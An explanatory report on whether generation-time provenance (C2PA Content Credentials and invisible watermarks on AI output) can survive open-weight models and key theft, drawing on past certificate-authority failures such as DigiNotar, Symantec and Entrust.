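# Whether generation-time provenance can survive open-weight models and key compromise

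## What generation-time provenance is and how it can fail

Generation-time provenance is a record of origin that a system attaches to content when creating it. The company running an AI model can add a mark that software can later read as a sign of where the model's images, audio or text came from. Companies use two kinds of mark. Signed metadata is digitally signed information about a file's origin that travels with the file. A watermark is a signal in the pixels, sound wave or choice of words that people do not perceive but a detector can pick up.

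Public debate blurs the distinction between metadata and watermarks. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, read 49 bills, laws and policy documents from the United States and the European Union. They found that "watermarking" sometimes meant only invisible signals, sometimes included metadata, and sometimes covered every method of tracing content. The term is worth reserving for invisible signals because metadata and watermarks fail in different ways. The distinction now matters legally too, because the EU's AI Act has required new generative AI systems to mark their output in machine-readable form since 2 August 2026, and the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

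### An image and a paragraph, from generation to check

When someone asks ChatGPT for a picture of a flooded high street, OpenAI's servers generate it and, by OpenAI's account, add two marks. One is SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google DeepMind developed. The other is a Content Credential, the public name for a manifest, which is a signed package of statements about a file. Manifests follow a format published by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body whose steering committee includes OpenAI, Google, Sony and the Associated Press.

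The signature depends on a pair of mathematically linked large numbers called keys. OpenAI keeps the signing key secret and publishes the public key. Its software computes a hash of the picture, a short string of characters that changes if even one pixel does, and writes it into the manifest. The software then uses the signing key to sign the manifest. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the signing key made the signature and that neither the manifest nor the picture has changed since. Nobody can work out the signing key from the public key in any practical amount of time.

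But anyone can make a pair of keys and call them OpenAI's. A certificate addresses this problem. It is a short document that ties a public key to a named party, signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the connection. Each checking tool has a trust list of the authorities whose certificates it accepts. If a key leaks, the authority can revoke the certificate by announcing that nobody should trust it any longer. Web browsers use the same system to check that a site really belongs to your bank, and C2PA deliberately adopted the web's certificate format, X.509. In a white paper, C2PA (2025) explains that it prefers established, "battle-tested" technology.

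The user now downloads the picture and posts it, and OpenAI no longer controls the file. The social platform may resize and recompress it, which can destroy the metadata. A viewer who doubts the picture can upload it to a public page where OpenAI checks for both marks. For that viewer to get the right answer, OpenAI must have marked the picture and kept its keys secure, the certificate authority must have certified the right party, and the trust list's maintainer must have kept the list current. The poster must also have left the marks alone, the platform must have preserved at least one of them, and the viewer must have thought to check.

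When a user pastes a paragraph written by Claude, Anthropic's model, into a post, there is no file to hold metadata, so identifying its source depends on the watermark. At many points in a sentence, several words would do equally well ("overcast" or "grey" for a cold day), and a random number ordinarily determines which one the model picks. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the watermark replaces the source of that randomness with a calculation from a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers don't notice the difference. A detector with the key can test whether the word choices follow it more closely than would be expected by chance. The result is a probability that becomes more reliable as the passage gets longer.

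With text, the mark is in the words themselves, so the platform has almost nothing to do. However, someone who sees the text in a feed cannot check it. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the text detector is in private preview, open to regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and similar bodies, plus some business customers. No certificate authority backs the result, so even those with access have to rely on Anthropic's own detector.

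The two kinds of mark also have opposite design goals. According to *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026), a signature should break when someone alters the document, while an AI watermark should survive considerable alteration.

### Hosted and open-weight models

Hosted models such as ChatGPT and Claude run on servers that the provider or its cloud partners control, so the provider can mark the output before the user receives it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that training produced, and anyone can download them, run the model on their own machine and alter it. Marking is then usually a step in software that the user controls, so the user can leave it out.

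Signing on a user's own machine is also less reliable, even when the user means no harm. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, that the owner of an ordinary PC can replace or modify any program on it, including the one that writes the manifest. Hardware can stop a thief from copying the signing key off the machine, but it does much less to stop a rogue program on that machine from using the key.

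### Two inferences

People want to draw two conclusions from marks. The presence inference is that if content carries X's mark, X's system was involved. The absence inference is that if content carries no mark, it is not AI-made.

A valid signature makes the presence inference strong, but the inference establishes less than most people assume. OpenAI warns that a mark does not show whether its tools generated the content or only edited it, and does not confirm the content's accuracy or context. Claude's mark can appear on an essay that a person wrote and Claude translated. Young and colleagues describe a more harmful case, in which someone uses AI to make a trivial edit to a genuine news photograph. The resulting credential accurately records that AI modified the picture, but a website that reduces it to an "AI" label will lead viewers to dismiss a real event. They propose showing where the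 edit is and what the original looked like.

Watermark detectors also flag some unmarked text, so how far to believe a flag depends on how common marked text is among the texts being checked. OpenAI tested its text watermark in the 24 official EU languages, with the detector set to raise false alarms on 1% of unmarked texts. Before the company strengthened the signal in the weaker languages, the detector caught 69.0% of marked texts in Spanish, the best result, and 42.2% in Romanian, the worst. In a set of 1,000 Spanish essays, 50 of them from ChatGPT with the watermark on, a detector at that setting would flag about 35 of the 50 and about 10 of the other 950, so more than one flag in five would be wrong. A stricter setting would cut the false alarms but miss more marked texts.

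Inferring from a missing watermark that AI was not used is much less reliable. In the same example, the detector finds no watermark in about 15 of the 50 ChatGPT essays, and in Romanian it would be 29. It also finds none in essays from Claude or Gemini, because a detector finds only the watermark whose key it has. Some AI output is also unmarked by design. ChatGPT watermarks its text only in the EU, customers who use OpenAI's programming interface have to switch the text watermark on, and the EU's code of practice does not call for watermarks in computer code or in passages under 200 tokens, about 150 English words. OpenAI and Anthropic both tell users that finding no watermark does not rule out AI, which is usually what someone checking a suspicious video wants to do.

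### Four ways the chain fails

Stripping is the accidental or deliberate loss of a mark. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing, format changes and screenshots among the things that destroy metadata, which is why the company adds a watermark as a second layer. Watermarks survive more of these changes, but heavy editing defeats them, and Young and colleagues expect that sophisticated attackers will too. Stripping weakens only the inference drawn from a missing mark, because marks that remain on other files still mean what they did before.

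Forgery, by contrast, puts a valid-looking mark on content that the named source did not make, which undermines the presence inference. Watermarks are more vulnerable to forgery than signatures. Susser and colleagues observe that the generator and detector share one key in most current schemes, so anyone who holds the detector could write the provider's watermark into other material. A forged mark may attribute an image to a company that never produced it, or discredit a real photograph by labeling it as AI-generated.

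Key compromise means that someone else gains the use of a provider's secret key. It does more damage than a single forgery, because every signature made with that key passes the check and a viewer cannot tell the thief's files from the owner's. Young and colleagues describe an AI image that passes for a camera photograph using a stolen certificate. A checking tool would catch it only if someone had reported the theft and updated the trust list. The presence inference fails for that signer. The absence inference can also weaken later if the authority revokes the certificate, because the signer's honest files then fail the check along with the fakes. A leaked watermark key weakens both inferences directly, since knowing the pattern helps an attacker remove or copy it.

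The simplest failure is non-participation, where the system that made the content never marked it. This includes older models, providers who see no reason to mark their output, and open-weight models whose users leave marking out. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* noted that the new marks would do nothing about images from less scrupulous sources. Non-participation defeats the absence inference, and better cryptography cannot fix this because there is no mark to protect. The presence inference still holds, since a valid OpenAI signature points to OpenAI however many other generators mark nothing.

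### Style detectors and camera credentials

Detection software such as Pangram uses a classifier, a model that learns from examples what AI output tends to look like, instead of a key or a planted signal. For text, it learns habits of phrasing. Because it doesn't require the generator to mark its output, it can be tried on content from open-weight models, where provenance doesn't help. But classifiers are unreliable. OpenAI once offered one for text and then withdrew it. For images and video, Young and colleagues guess that Microsoft's in-house detectors reach about 95% accuracy on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. They also cite research in which attacks pushed some detectors' catch rate below 70%, and in certain cases below 30%. They add that as a detector improves, people trust it more, so its rare misses do more harm. This applies to watermark detectors too.

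Google's Pixel 10 phone and recent cameras from Nikon, Leica and Canon can sign photographs using the same C2PA standard, which lets a viewer check that a picture came from a camera rather than an AI model. A photojournalist wants to keep that credential, while someone passing off a synthetic picture as real wants to remove its AI mark. Susser and colleagues therefore hold that a mark of authenticity must above all be hard to forge, and an AI mark must above all be hard to remove.

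A missing camera credential would mean that a photograph is probably fake only if nearly all honest photographs carried one. Camera credentials still tempt people to make this inference, which is the reverse of the absence inference. In its explainer, C2PA answers "Should I distrust media without Content Credentials?" with "Maybe" and says it does not want a two-tier media system. Distrusting media without credentials would do the most harm to people who film abuses on whatever phone they have.

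### What the two sides disagree about

Supporters of marking mostly concede that it can fail. In VentureBeat's *Invisible AI watermarks won't stop bad actors*, the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell argued that marks will be the right tool for the vast majority of users, who want to trace content for ordinary reasons such as consent, credit and payment. Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, rated watermarks as accurate and harder to erase or forge than the alternatives, but granted that a motivated person can degrade them. Susser and colleagues compare watermarks to wastewater testing, which tracks a disease through a town without diagnosing anyone. A weak mark on millions of items can show how much of a music service or a preprint archive is synthetic, and removing marks at that scale would be laborious.

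Critics answer that the most worrying content is the least likely to carry a mark. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond watermarks* notes that watermarks can be removed or faked and that some open-source models never add them, and concludes that C2PA will not solve online disinformation. Someone planning a fraud chooses tools that avoid marks, so a system that marks 95% of all AI images might still mark very few of the fraudulent ones.

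Much of the argument depends on what decision the mark is used for, because supporters count items while critics weigh harm. The critics have the stronger case on single suspicious items, and Susser and colleagues agree. A university that wants to know roughly how much coursework passes through chatbots can tolerate many misses if it treats the figure as a minimum. Even then, it would have to watch which models students use, since a move from hosted to open-weight models would look like a fall in AI writing.

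## How signed metadata is created and checked

When a user asks Claude for a bar chart and downloads it as a PNG, the file contains a Content Credential. Anthropic attaches one to supported file types such as PNG and JPEG, in the Claude apps and through its API. The credential is a manifest in C2PA's format, which has the same parts whether it comes from a chatbot, a phone or a photo editor. C2PA (2026) defined those parts in version 2.3 of its specification, published in January. Version 2.4 was online by July, when C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) came out.

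### Building a manifest

A manifest starts with a set of statements about the file, which C2PA calls assertions. They can include the camera model, edits, a thumbnail or almost anything else, since companies may define their own. Only two are compulsory. One records whether the software created the file or opened an existing one, and the other ties the manifest to the file's content.

C2PA divides assertions into two lists. The signer is responsible for everything on the "created" list but not for the "gathered" list, which holds material the software received from elsewhere, such as a caption a person typed. A viewer could easily miss the difference if a website displays both under one badge.

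The required link to the content is a hash, which the specification calls a hard binding. The manifest normally sits inside the file and cannot contain a hash of itself, so the software excludes the manifest from the hash. It may also exclude other parts of the file, including ordinary metadata such as the location a phone writes into a photo. C2PA recommends including that metadata in the hash, but even then the signer does not vouch for it. A GPS position counts as the signer's statement only if the signer has copied it into a created assertion.

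The software then writes the claim, a short document that lists every assertion with its hash, and signs the claim with the signing key. If someone retouches the Claude chart to make one bar taller, the file no longer matches the hash in the manifest. If they replace that hash, the assertion no longer matches the claim. If they correct the claim, the signature no longer matches, and they can't make a new one without the original signing key. They can still sign the new claim with a different key of their own, so the check also depends on whose key was used.

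A large certificate authority usually certifies a subordinate authority, which in turn certifies the signer. The signer therefore includes in the manifest its own certificate and those of any intermediate authorities. The checking tool only needs to hold the certificate at the top of this chain, which is on its trust list.

Certificates expire, but a picture may circulate for decades. The signing software can therefore send a hash of the signature to a timestamp authority, an independent service that signs the hash together with the current time. The authority never sees the picture. If the signer's certificate expires in March 2027, a tool that checks the file in 2030 uses the date in the timestamp and accepts the signature. Without a timestamp, the file fails the check from March 2027 on, even if it is unaltered. An offline camera can add the timestamp later if the certificate is still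 valid, as C2PA explained in its 2025 white paper. A timestamp shows only that the signature existed by a certain date, not when the picture was taken, because an old photograph can be signed today.

When someone opens a signed file in an editor that supports C2PA, the editor checks the old manifest, records the result, and adds a new manifest with a new hash and its own signature. The old manifest stays in the file as part of the record of an "ingredient". A later viewer can still verify the signature on Claude's original manifest, but cannot verify Claude's hash, because the original pixels are gone. The viewer has to trust the editor's claim that this picture began as that chart.

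### What a checking tool does

C2PA leaves the order of most checks to developers, but it does require the tool to settle the date before it judges the certificates. A run might go like this:

1. Find the manifest, either inside the file or at a web address linked to it. If edits have added several, take the newest.
2. Read the claim, and reject it if compulsory fields are missing.
3. Check the timestamp. If it is sound, use its date for the next steps; if not, use today's.
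4. Follow the certificates up to an authority on the trust list, and look for any sign of revocation.
5. Verify the signature on the claim with the public key in the signer's certificate.
6. Hash each assertion and compare the results with the list in the claim.
7. Check the manifests of any ingredients.
8. Hash the file itself and compare.

C2PA sorts manifests into three grades, each of which includes the requirements of the one before. A Well-Formed manifest follows the rules of the format. In a Valid manifest, the signature also matches, the certificate was in force at the time, and the checking tool found no revocation. A Trusted manifest also has a certificate that leads to an authority on the trust list. The file is checked separately and is valid if its hash matches and its manifest is at least Valid. If a manifest falls short of Valid, C2PA asks tools either not to display its information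 or to warn viewers against attributing that information to the signer.

A failed check is harder to interpret than a successful one. The hash check fails if someone retouches a face, but also if a messaging app shrinks the picture to save data. The tool cannot distinguish a changed file from one paired with the wrong manifest, and C2PA assigns both cases the same error code. A broken credential is therefore weak evidence that anyone tried to deceive.

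### What a pass proves

A Trusted manifest that matches its file proves that someone with access to a particular signer's key signed the file, and that the content covered by the hash has not changed since. It does not prove that the manifest's statements are true, and C2PA's guiding principles bar the standard from judging whether provenance data is good or bad. C2PA's threat analysis gives the example of a camera pointed at a high-definition television. The camera correctly signs what came through its lens, so every check passes, but the viewer mistakes the picture for one of a real event.

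Since C2PA released version 2.0 of its specification in January 2024, the signer has been a piece of hardware or software, not a person. C2PA has also removed identified people from its standard statements. A photographer's name in a manifest is usually text the photographer typed.

Anthropic explains that Claude's credential, like the watermark in Claude's text, shows only that Claude processed a file. Claude may have drawn the picture or just converted a holiday photo to another format. A C2PA manifest can distinguish these cases, because it must record whether the software created or opened the file and can list the original as an ingredient. But Anthropic tells the public only that the label means Claude processed the file, so readers should not assume more from it.

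Coverage also has gaps. Anthropic says it adds credentials to files in its own apps and API and in Claude on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. It does not list Google's cloud, though supported Claude models there watermark their text. Anthropic's free Content Checker looks for Claude's own credentials.

### Why the tool needs a trust list

In autumn 2023, Leica released the M11-P, the first camera to sign its photographs with Content Credentials. Within weeks, a technology writer made a certificate with the name "Leica Camera AG" and used it to sign a picture from a Game Boy Camera, a 1990s toy. Adobe's public checking site attributed the picture to Leica and displayed the company's logo.

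The signature matched and nobody had altered the file. But anyone can write any name into a certificate, and Adobe's website seemed to check only the name. Comparing the key with Leica's real public key would have exposed the fake. Defenders of the standard blamed the website. That is partly fair, but in 2023 C2PA had no official list of authorities for the site to consult.

C2PA introduced a default trust list a few months later, in version 2.0. Version 2.1, from September 2024, defined the Trusted grade, and version 2.2, from May 2025, limited the list to certificates that authorities issue specifically for signing claims. According to C2PA, the list remained an unofficial, internal document until the organisation opened its conformance programme to the public in 2025. Authorities on the list may now issue working certificates only to products that have passed the programme, as the authority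 SSL.com explains in its guide *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*. DigiCert (2025), one of the first authorities on the list, also supplies timestamps. *Trust lists*, a page from the Content Authenticity Initiative, the Adobe-led group that promotes Content Credentials, says that checking tools in the programme must consult the list. These tools should now report the homemade Leica certificate as untrusted.

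Tools outside the programme can still show any logo. Tools that follow the rules may accept extra authorities, and users may keep a private "address book" of signers they trust, so two tools can give different results for the same file. C2PA's text is also unclear about homemade certificates. Its definitions allow a manifest to be Valid without being Trusted, and tools have to warn viewers only when a manifest is not Valid. Yet its instructions for checking signatures require the tool to reject a claim whose certificates lead to no listed authority. A developer who followed only the definitions could display the fake Leica credential without a warning, leaving out only the word "Trusted".

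### Where the signing key sits

A trust list identifies who holds a key, but a signature is only as reliable as the holder's control of that key. A hosted service such as ChatGPT or Claude can keep its key on servers that users can't access, so a thief would have to break into the signing service or steal a login to it. C2PA lists both as threats. If a service signs millions of files with one key, a single theft casts doubt on all of them.

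A camera or phone often has to sign without a connection, so its key is stored on the device, ideally in a chip that can use the key without revealing it. An attacker can buy the device and work on it for as long as they like. If each device has its own key, an attacker who extracts one can forge pictures from that device only. But the chip signs whatever the rest of the camera passes to it. C2PA's analysis includes attackers who get a camera to sign images that never came through its lens, and Nikon discovered in 2025 that one of its models would sign a picture it had not taken.

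Ordinary software is the weakest place for a signing key because the PC's owner controls the program that signs. A desktop program can send its claims to a remote server for signing, which keeps the key safe, but the server signs whatever the program sends. If someone runs an image model at home with the key on the same machine, they control the key, so the signature still depends on their honesty, which it was meant to make unnecessary.

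### How the conformance programme grades products

C2PA's conformance programme grades how well a product protects its whole signing process, including the key. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, an applicant signs a legal agreement and describes its product's security design, including how it generates and stores keys and guards against misuse. Of the two assurance levels, Level 2 gives greater confidence that the product signs only what its makers intended.

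C2PA sets the highest level a design can reach, but an individual copy may receive a lower one. For example, an app might earn level 2 on phones with a secure chip and level 1 on phones without. The certificate authority writes the level into the certificate, where a checking tool can read it. This is useful because the Trusted grade is the same for every level. But the authority judges a product's condition when it issues the certificate, so a level 2 certificate does not show whether someone has tampered with the device since.

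It is less clear how much checking a level reflects. In the programme's first phase, applicants only declared that they met the requirements, because audits were complicated and C2PA wanted to launch quickly, according to Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), notes on a talk to a digital-trust group. C2PA's 2026 FAQ describes a stricter process, in which an "Administering Authority" vets each product and the product must undergo a conformance and security evaluation before it can get a certificate, but the applicant still supplies the evidence, such as diagrams and documentation. C2PA's 2025 white paper says the programme allows third-party testing, which is weaker than requiring it.

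C2PA reported in 2026 that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials. That figure measures use of the standard, which does not require passing the conformance programme. C2PA publishes a separate list of conforming products.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a short white paper by security researchers that was published in April and summarises a longer technical study, concluded that people should not yet rely on C2PA for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. The reliance on applicants' own evidence supports that caution where someone has a strong motive to forge. This reliance matters less for a label on a Claude chart, which few people would gain by faking. The warning about journalism is awkward because camera makers have promoted C2PA most for news photography.

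### Finding a manifest after the metadata is gone

Many platforms drop metadata, including the C2PA manifest, when a user uploads a file. To make the manifest recoverable, C2PA lets the signer put a copy in a repository, a searchable store of manifests, and record a "soft binding" in the manifest. The soft binding can be an invisible watermark that carries an identifier, or a fingerprint, which is a set of features computed from the picture that stay much the same when it is resized or recompressed. A tool given a file without its manifest can read the watermark or compute the fingerprint, query the repository and retrieve the manifest. Version 2.2 of the specification added a standard way to make that query.

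A watermark can point to one specific manifest, but the signer has to add it before publishing the picture. A fingerprint does not change the picture, but it is less certain because two similar pictures may have similar fingerprints, so a search may return the wrong manifest.

Even the right manifest proves less about a recompressed copy than about the original file. Its signature still verifies, but its hash does not match the copy, and C2PA forbids software from using a soft binding in place of the hash. The viewer learns that the signer once signed a file closely resembling this one, but someone may since have changed a detail without destroying the watermark. If the manifest includes a thumbnail, which the signature covers, the viewer can compare it with the copy by eye.

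Recovery also requires that the signer stored the manifest, that somebody keeps the repository running, and that the checking tool can find the repository and read that particular watermark. The watermark must also still be in the image. If someone copies it onto another image, the tool will retrieve an unrelated manifest.

Claude's images do not appear to have such a trail, since Anthropic describes watermarks only for text. If so, a screenshot of the bar chart would carry no mark of its origin, while a screenshot of a ChatGPT picture may still contain its SynthID watermark.

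## What breaches of certificate authorities show

C2PA's trust list is modeled on the lists of certificate authorities that web browsers have used since the 1990s. In general, any authority on a browser's list can vouch for any site. Failures of certificate authorities have been publicly known since at least 2001, so there is a long record of how this kind of delegated trust breaks and which repairs help.

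### DigiNotar and Comodo

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority. Browsers worldwide accepted its certificates, and the Dutch government relied on them for its own services. In June 2011 an intruder broke into its network and on 10 July began issuing certificates in other organisations' names. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the security firm Fox-IT's report on its investigation for the Dutch interior ministry, identified 531 rogue certificates and warned that the list was incomplete.

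One of the fraudulent DigiNotar certificates covered Google's sites, and someone used it to intercept the traffic of Google users, almost all of them in Iran. The estimate of 300,000 victims comes from DigiNotar's servers, which received requests from 298,140 internet addresses to check whether the Google certificate was still valid. The investigators called this a very rough figure, because several people can share an address and some old browsers didn't check.

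DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July, when an automated test that had stopped working came back into service and showed that the certificates issued did not match the office records. The company revoked the rogue certificates it could find and believed by the end of July that it had contained the problem, but it had missed the one for Google. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google forum about a warning in Chrome, which ran an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites. Without that check, Chrome would have accepted the certificate.

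The intruder could issue certificates from DigiNotar's servers whenever a signing key was active, without removing the key from its secure hardware. The intruder had compromised all eight servers that issued certificates and tampered with the logs stored on them, so a clean log was not reliable evidence. DigiNotar's software may also have been able to produce rogue certificates that matched honest ones down to the serial number. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected authorities, honest or not.

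The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, most browser makers did the same, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September. But its government certificates stayed in force until 28 September and most of the others until 1 November. The Dutch tax administration kept using DigiNotar certificates after that, with extra precautions.

Comodo, a much larger authority, had survived a similar attack that March. According to Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011), an attacker took over one account at a partner company and used it to order nine certificates, for sites including Google, Yahoo and Skype. Comodo revoked all nine as soon as it found them and alerted the browser makers. It saw only one in use on the internet. SecurityWeek's *Fraudulent SSL Certificate Warning* reported that Mozilla updated Firefox to block the certificates. Comodo suspected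 a government, and Fox-IT later found the same intruder's signature on a DigiNotar server. Comodo suffered less damage than DigiNotar largely because its own systems were intact, so it could list exactly which certificates to revoke.

### Symantec and Entrust

Symantec lost the browsers' trust without a break-in. In 2015 it issued about 2,600 certificates that nobody had requested, some of them for google.com, according to *Quantifying Untrusted Symantec Certificates* (2018). Google responded by requiring Symantec to record every certificate in public logs. In January 2017 a researcher searching such logs found other suspicious certificates and posted them to a Mozilla discussion group.

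Symantec first said that 127 certificates were affected. By March, Google counted at least 30,000, issued over several years, and said that Symantec had let at least four outside parties issue certificates without proper supervision. Symantec called this exaggerated and told SC Magazine and others that the true number was 127. Google's main complaint, which did not depend on the total, was that Symantec had known of its partners' failings and had not disclosed them.

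Symantec was too large for browsers to drop at once. Its certificates made up more than 30% of all valid certificates in January 2015, and according to Firefox data, they accounted for 42% of that browser's certificate checks. Google feared that sudden removal would cause so many errors that people would learn to ignore security warnings. Some website owners objected even to a gradual removal, because they would have to replace certificates they had bought in good faith.

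Under Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), Chrome would reject Symantec's older certificates from April 2018 and, from October 2018, all certificates from its old systems. The second date was 21 months after the first posting. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes the removal as a consensus among browser makers. Symantec sold the business to DigiCert, which is now one of the authorities on C2PA's list.

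By 2024 Google was willing to act against a certificate authority for poor conduct alone. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, citing six years of broken rules and unkept promises to improve, but did not allege that anyone had been attacked. Entrust's chief executive told customers that the events had "no security implications" (quoted in Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*). Both could be right, since a browser maker should act before poor conduct leads to harm. Chrome went on accepting certificates that Entrust had issued by 11 November 2024, so sites had until their certificates expired to find another supplier.

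### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a free service at the address 1.1.1.1 that looks up the numeric addresses of websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025 a Croatian authority, Fina CA, issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said it had made an error entering the addresses during internal tests. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports no evidence of misuse, though the company could not verify Fina's assurance that it had destroyed the keys. Microsoft's trust list included Fina, but those of Apple, Android, Mozilla and Chrome did not.

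Fina had put the certificates in the public logs, where anyone could have found them. Cloudflare operates such logs and runs a service that alerts customers to certificates issued in their names, yet it failed to watch for certificates issued in its own. Its system did not raise alerts for IP addresses. It also produced so many alerts about Cloudflare's other names that the company had not switched it on for all of them. One of the unauthorised certificates remained valid for more than three months.

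Cloudflare then mishandled two private reports. It responded only when Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, described the certificates on a public mailing list on 3 September. Microsoft began blocking the certificates that evening, and Fina had revoked the last of them by the next morning. Cloudflare called the discovery lucky, because most software that uses 1.1.1.1 does not require certificates to appear in a log.

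### What the incident counts add

Most failures are more mundane than these. *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI's Known Incidents)*, by Serrano, Hadan and Camp, reviewed more than 1,300 reports, mainly from Mozilla's public bug tracker, and confirmed 379 incidents. One dates from 2001 and the rest from 2008 to early 2019. The most common type, with 146 cases, was a certificate with incorrectly completed fields.

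Software bugs caused 91 of the incidents, or 24%. In 69, the authority misunderstood a rule or did not know about it. In 52, or 14%, it knew the rule and put its own business first, for example by backdating certificates to get around a ban on an obsolete algorithm. Only 11 incidents involved hackers breaking into an authority or one of its partners.

Certificate authorities reported only 67 of the 379 incidents themselves, and none of the 12 in which someone obtained a rogue certificate. Outsiders had to find most of the problems. C2PA's conformance programme could have the same weakness, because applicants supply the evidence about their own products.

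The study cannot include failures nobody noticed, and Serrano and colleagues suspect it misses tens of them. Reported incidents rose sharply in later years, which they interpret as a sign of chronic trouble. The rise may also partly reflect better detection, because public logs made mistakes much easier to find in those years. *PKI incident reporting trends* (Abbott, Blasio and colleagues, 2025) found 597 reports in Mozilla's tracker up to the end of 2021, against 348 in the earlier study, and better detection may partly explain the higher count too.

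### How the web's repairs work

Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs, grew out of the DigiNotar breach. Several independent organisations run the logs, including Google and Cloudflare. When an authority issues a certificate, it sends a copy to the logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp as a receipt. Many browsers now reject a certificate without receipts from at least two logs. Domain owners can watch the logs for certificates they did not order.

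Logging makes a false certificate hard to use in secret, though it does not prevent one from being issued. With such logs in 2011, Google could have seen the DigiNotar certificate weeks before a Gmail user reported it. If the intruder had kept it out of the logs, browsers that require log receipts would have refused it. But as Cloudflare's lapse shows, the logs help only if the domain owner monitors them or someone else happens to look.

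The logs also made it easier to remove an authority. An authority writes the date in each certificate itself, so one that has lost the browsers' trust could backdate new certificates to escape a cut-off, but it can't change the date on a log's receipt. Chrome used those receipts to separate Entrust's old certificates from its new ones, so it could reject the new ones without immediately breaking the sites of Entrust's existing customers.

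Revocation has worked less well. A browser can consult a list of revoked certificates or ask the authority's server about a particular certificate. The CA/Browser Forum, where authorities and browser makers agree on rules, explained the weaknesses in *Ballot SC081v3* (2025). A single page may load material from dozens of sites, each requiring its own query. Slow answers delay the page, and the browser may give up waiting. Live queries also raise privacy concerns. Both methods depend on the authority revoking the certificate, which the Forum admits often does not happen on time, even when the rules require it within 24 hours.

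Expiry avoids these problems because a browser needs only a clock to check it. The Forum therefore voted in April 2025 to shorten certificate lifetimes, with 25 authorities and all four voting browser makers in favour and nobody against. The maximum was 398 days, and Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming* gives the new limits as 200 days from 15 March 2026, 100 days from March 2027 and 47 days from March 2029. If revocation fails, a thief who steals the key to a new certificate could use it for up to 13 months under the old limit, but for less than seven weeks under the 47-day limit.

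Authorities will also have to recheck more often that a customer controls the domain name. They could once rely on a check for 398 days. The limit is now 200 days, as CA/Browser Forum (2026) confirmed in July, and it will fall to 10 days.

### Signed software

A website presents its certificate on every visit, so its owner can replace a bad one. A signed program, like a signed photograph, may sit on a disk for years after its certificate expires. Software makers sign programs so that Windows and antivirus tools can tell where they came from, and criminals want these signatures because they help malicious programs get past those checks.

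*Certified Malware*, by Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, measured this abuse. The researchers reviewed more than 150,000 malware samples from 2014 and found 325 with signatures, according to Threatpost's *Assessing Weaknesses in Public Key Infrastructure*. Of these, 189 had valid signatures and 136 had malformed ones, according to Security Affairs' *Malware signed with stolen Digital code-signing certificates continues to bypass security software*. Signed malware was therefore rare, at about 0.2% of the samples, but the count doesn't measure the harm. Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, was signed. *Issued for Abuse*, by Kozák, Gates and colleagues (2018), studied four leading sellers in the underground trade in certificates.

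The usual defence is to revoke the certificate. But about two thirds of the compromised certificates in one team's earlier research had not been revoked, according to slides for its follow-up study, *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018). To find out why, *The Broken Shield* combined seven datasets, including a very large collection of code-signing certificates. It examined how compromised certificates are discovered, how long authorities then take to revoke them, and whether revocation information reaches users' computers. It found failures at each stage, and some computers still trusted revoked certificates.

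One of these failures bears directly on signed media. Windows still accepts a program whose certificate has expired or been revoked if a trusted timestamp shows that it was signed early enough. When a key is stolen, the authority has to choose a date from which signatures no longer count. Suppose a thief takes a company's key on 1 March and the company notices on 1 June. If the authority sets the date at 1 June, malware that the thief signed and timestamped in April still passes. If it chooses 1 March, the thief's programs fail, but so do the legitimate programs the company has signed since then. Kim and colleagues found that authorities sometimes set the wrong date, which left signed malware valid after revocation.

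CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025) has since cut the maximum life of a code-signing certificate from 39 months to 460 days, starting in March 2026. This gives a thief less time to sign new programs with a stolen key, but it does not affect malware that already has a valid timestamp. Microsoft proposed the change and cast the only vote among the companies whose software checks the certificates.

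### Which repairs carry over to media files

Shorter certificate lifetimes would help media about as much as they help software. They would limit how long someone could sign new pictures with a stolen key, but fakes already timestamped would stay in circulation.

Public logs of certificates would reveal those issued to impostors, but not the theft of a key. If an authority gave a stranger a certificate in Leica's name, Leica could find it in a log, as Cloudflare could have found Fina's. If someone stole Leica's key, the thief would be using a certificate that Leica had ordered, so the log would show nothing unusual. Catching the theft would require a log of every signature, so that Leica could look for pictures its cameras had not taken. Such a log would be enormous, and it could expose photographers who need to hide when they were working.

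Browser makers' power to remove an authority is the hardest repair to copy for pictures. Four browser makers account for most web browsing. When they reject an authority, visitors to the affected sites see a full-page warning, and the owners hurry to buy new certificates. No company has similar control over pictures, which people see in social feeds, messages, news sites and search results. Removing an authority from C2PA's list affects only tools that consult the list. Even Windows, which one company controls, failed to pass on every revocation.

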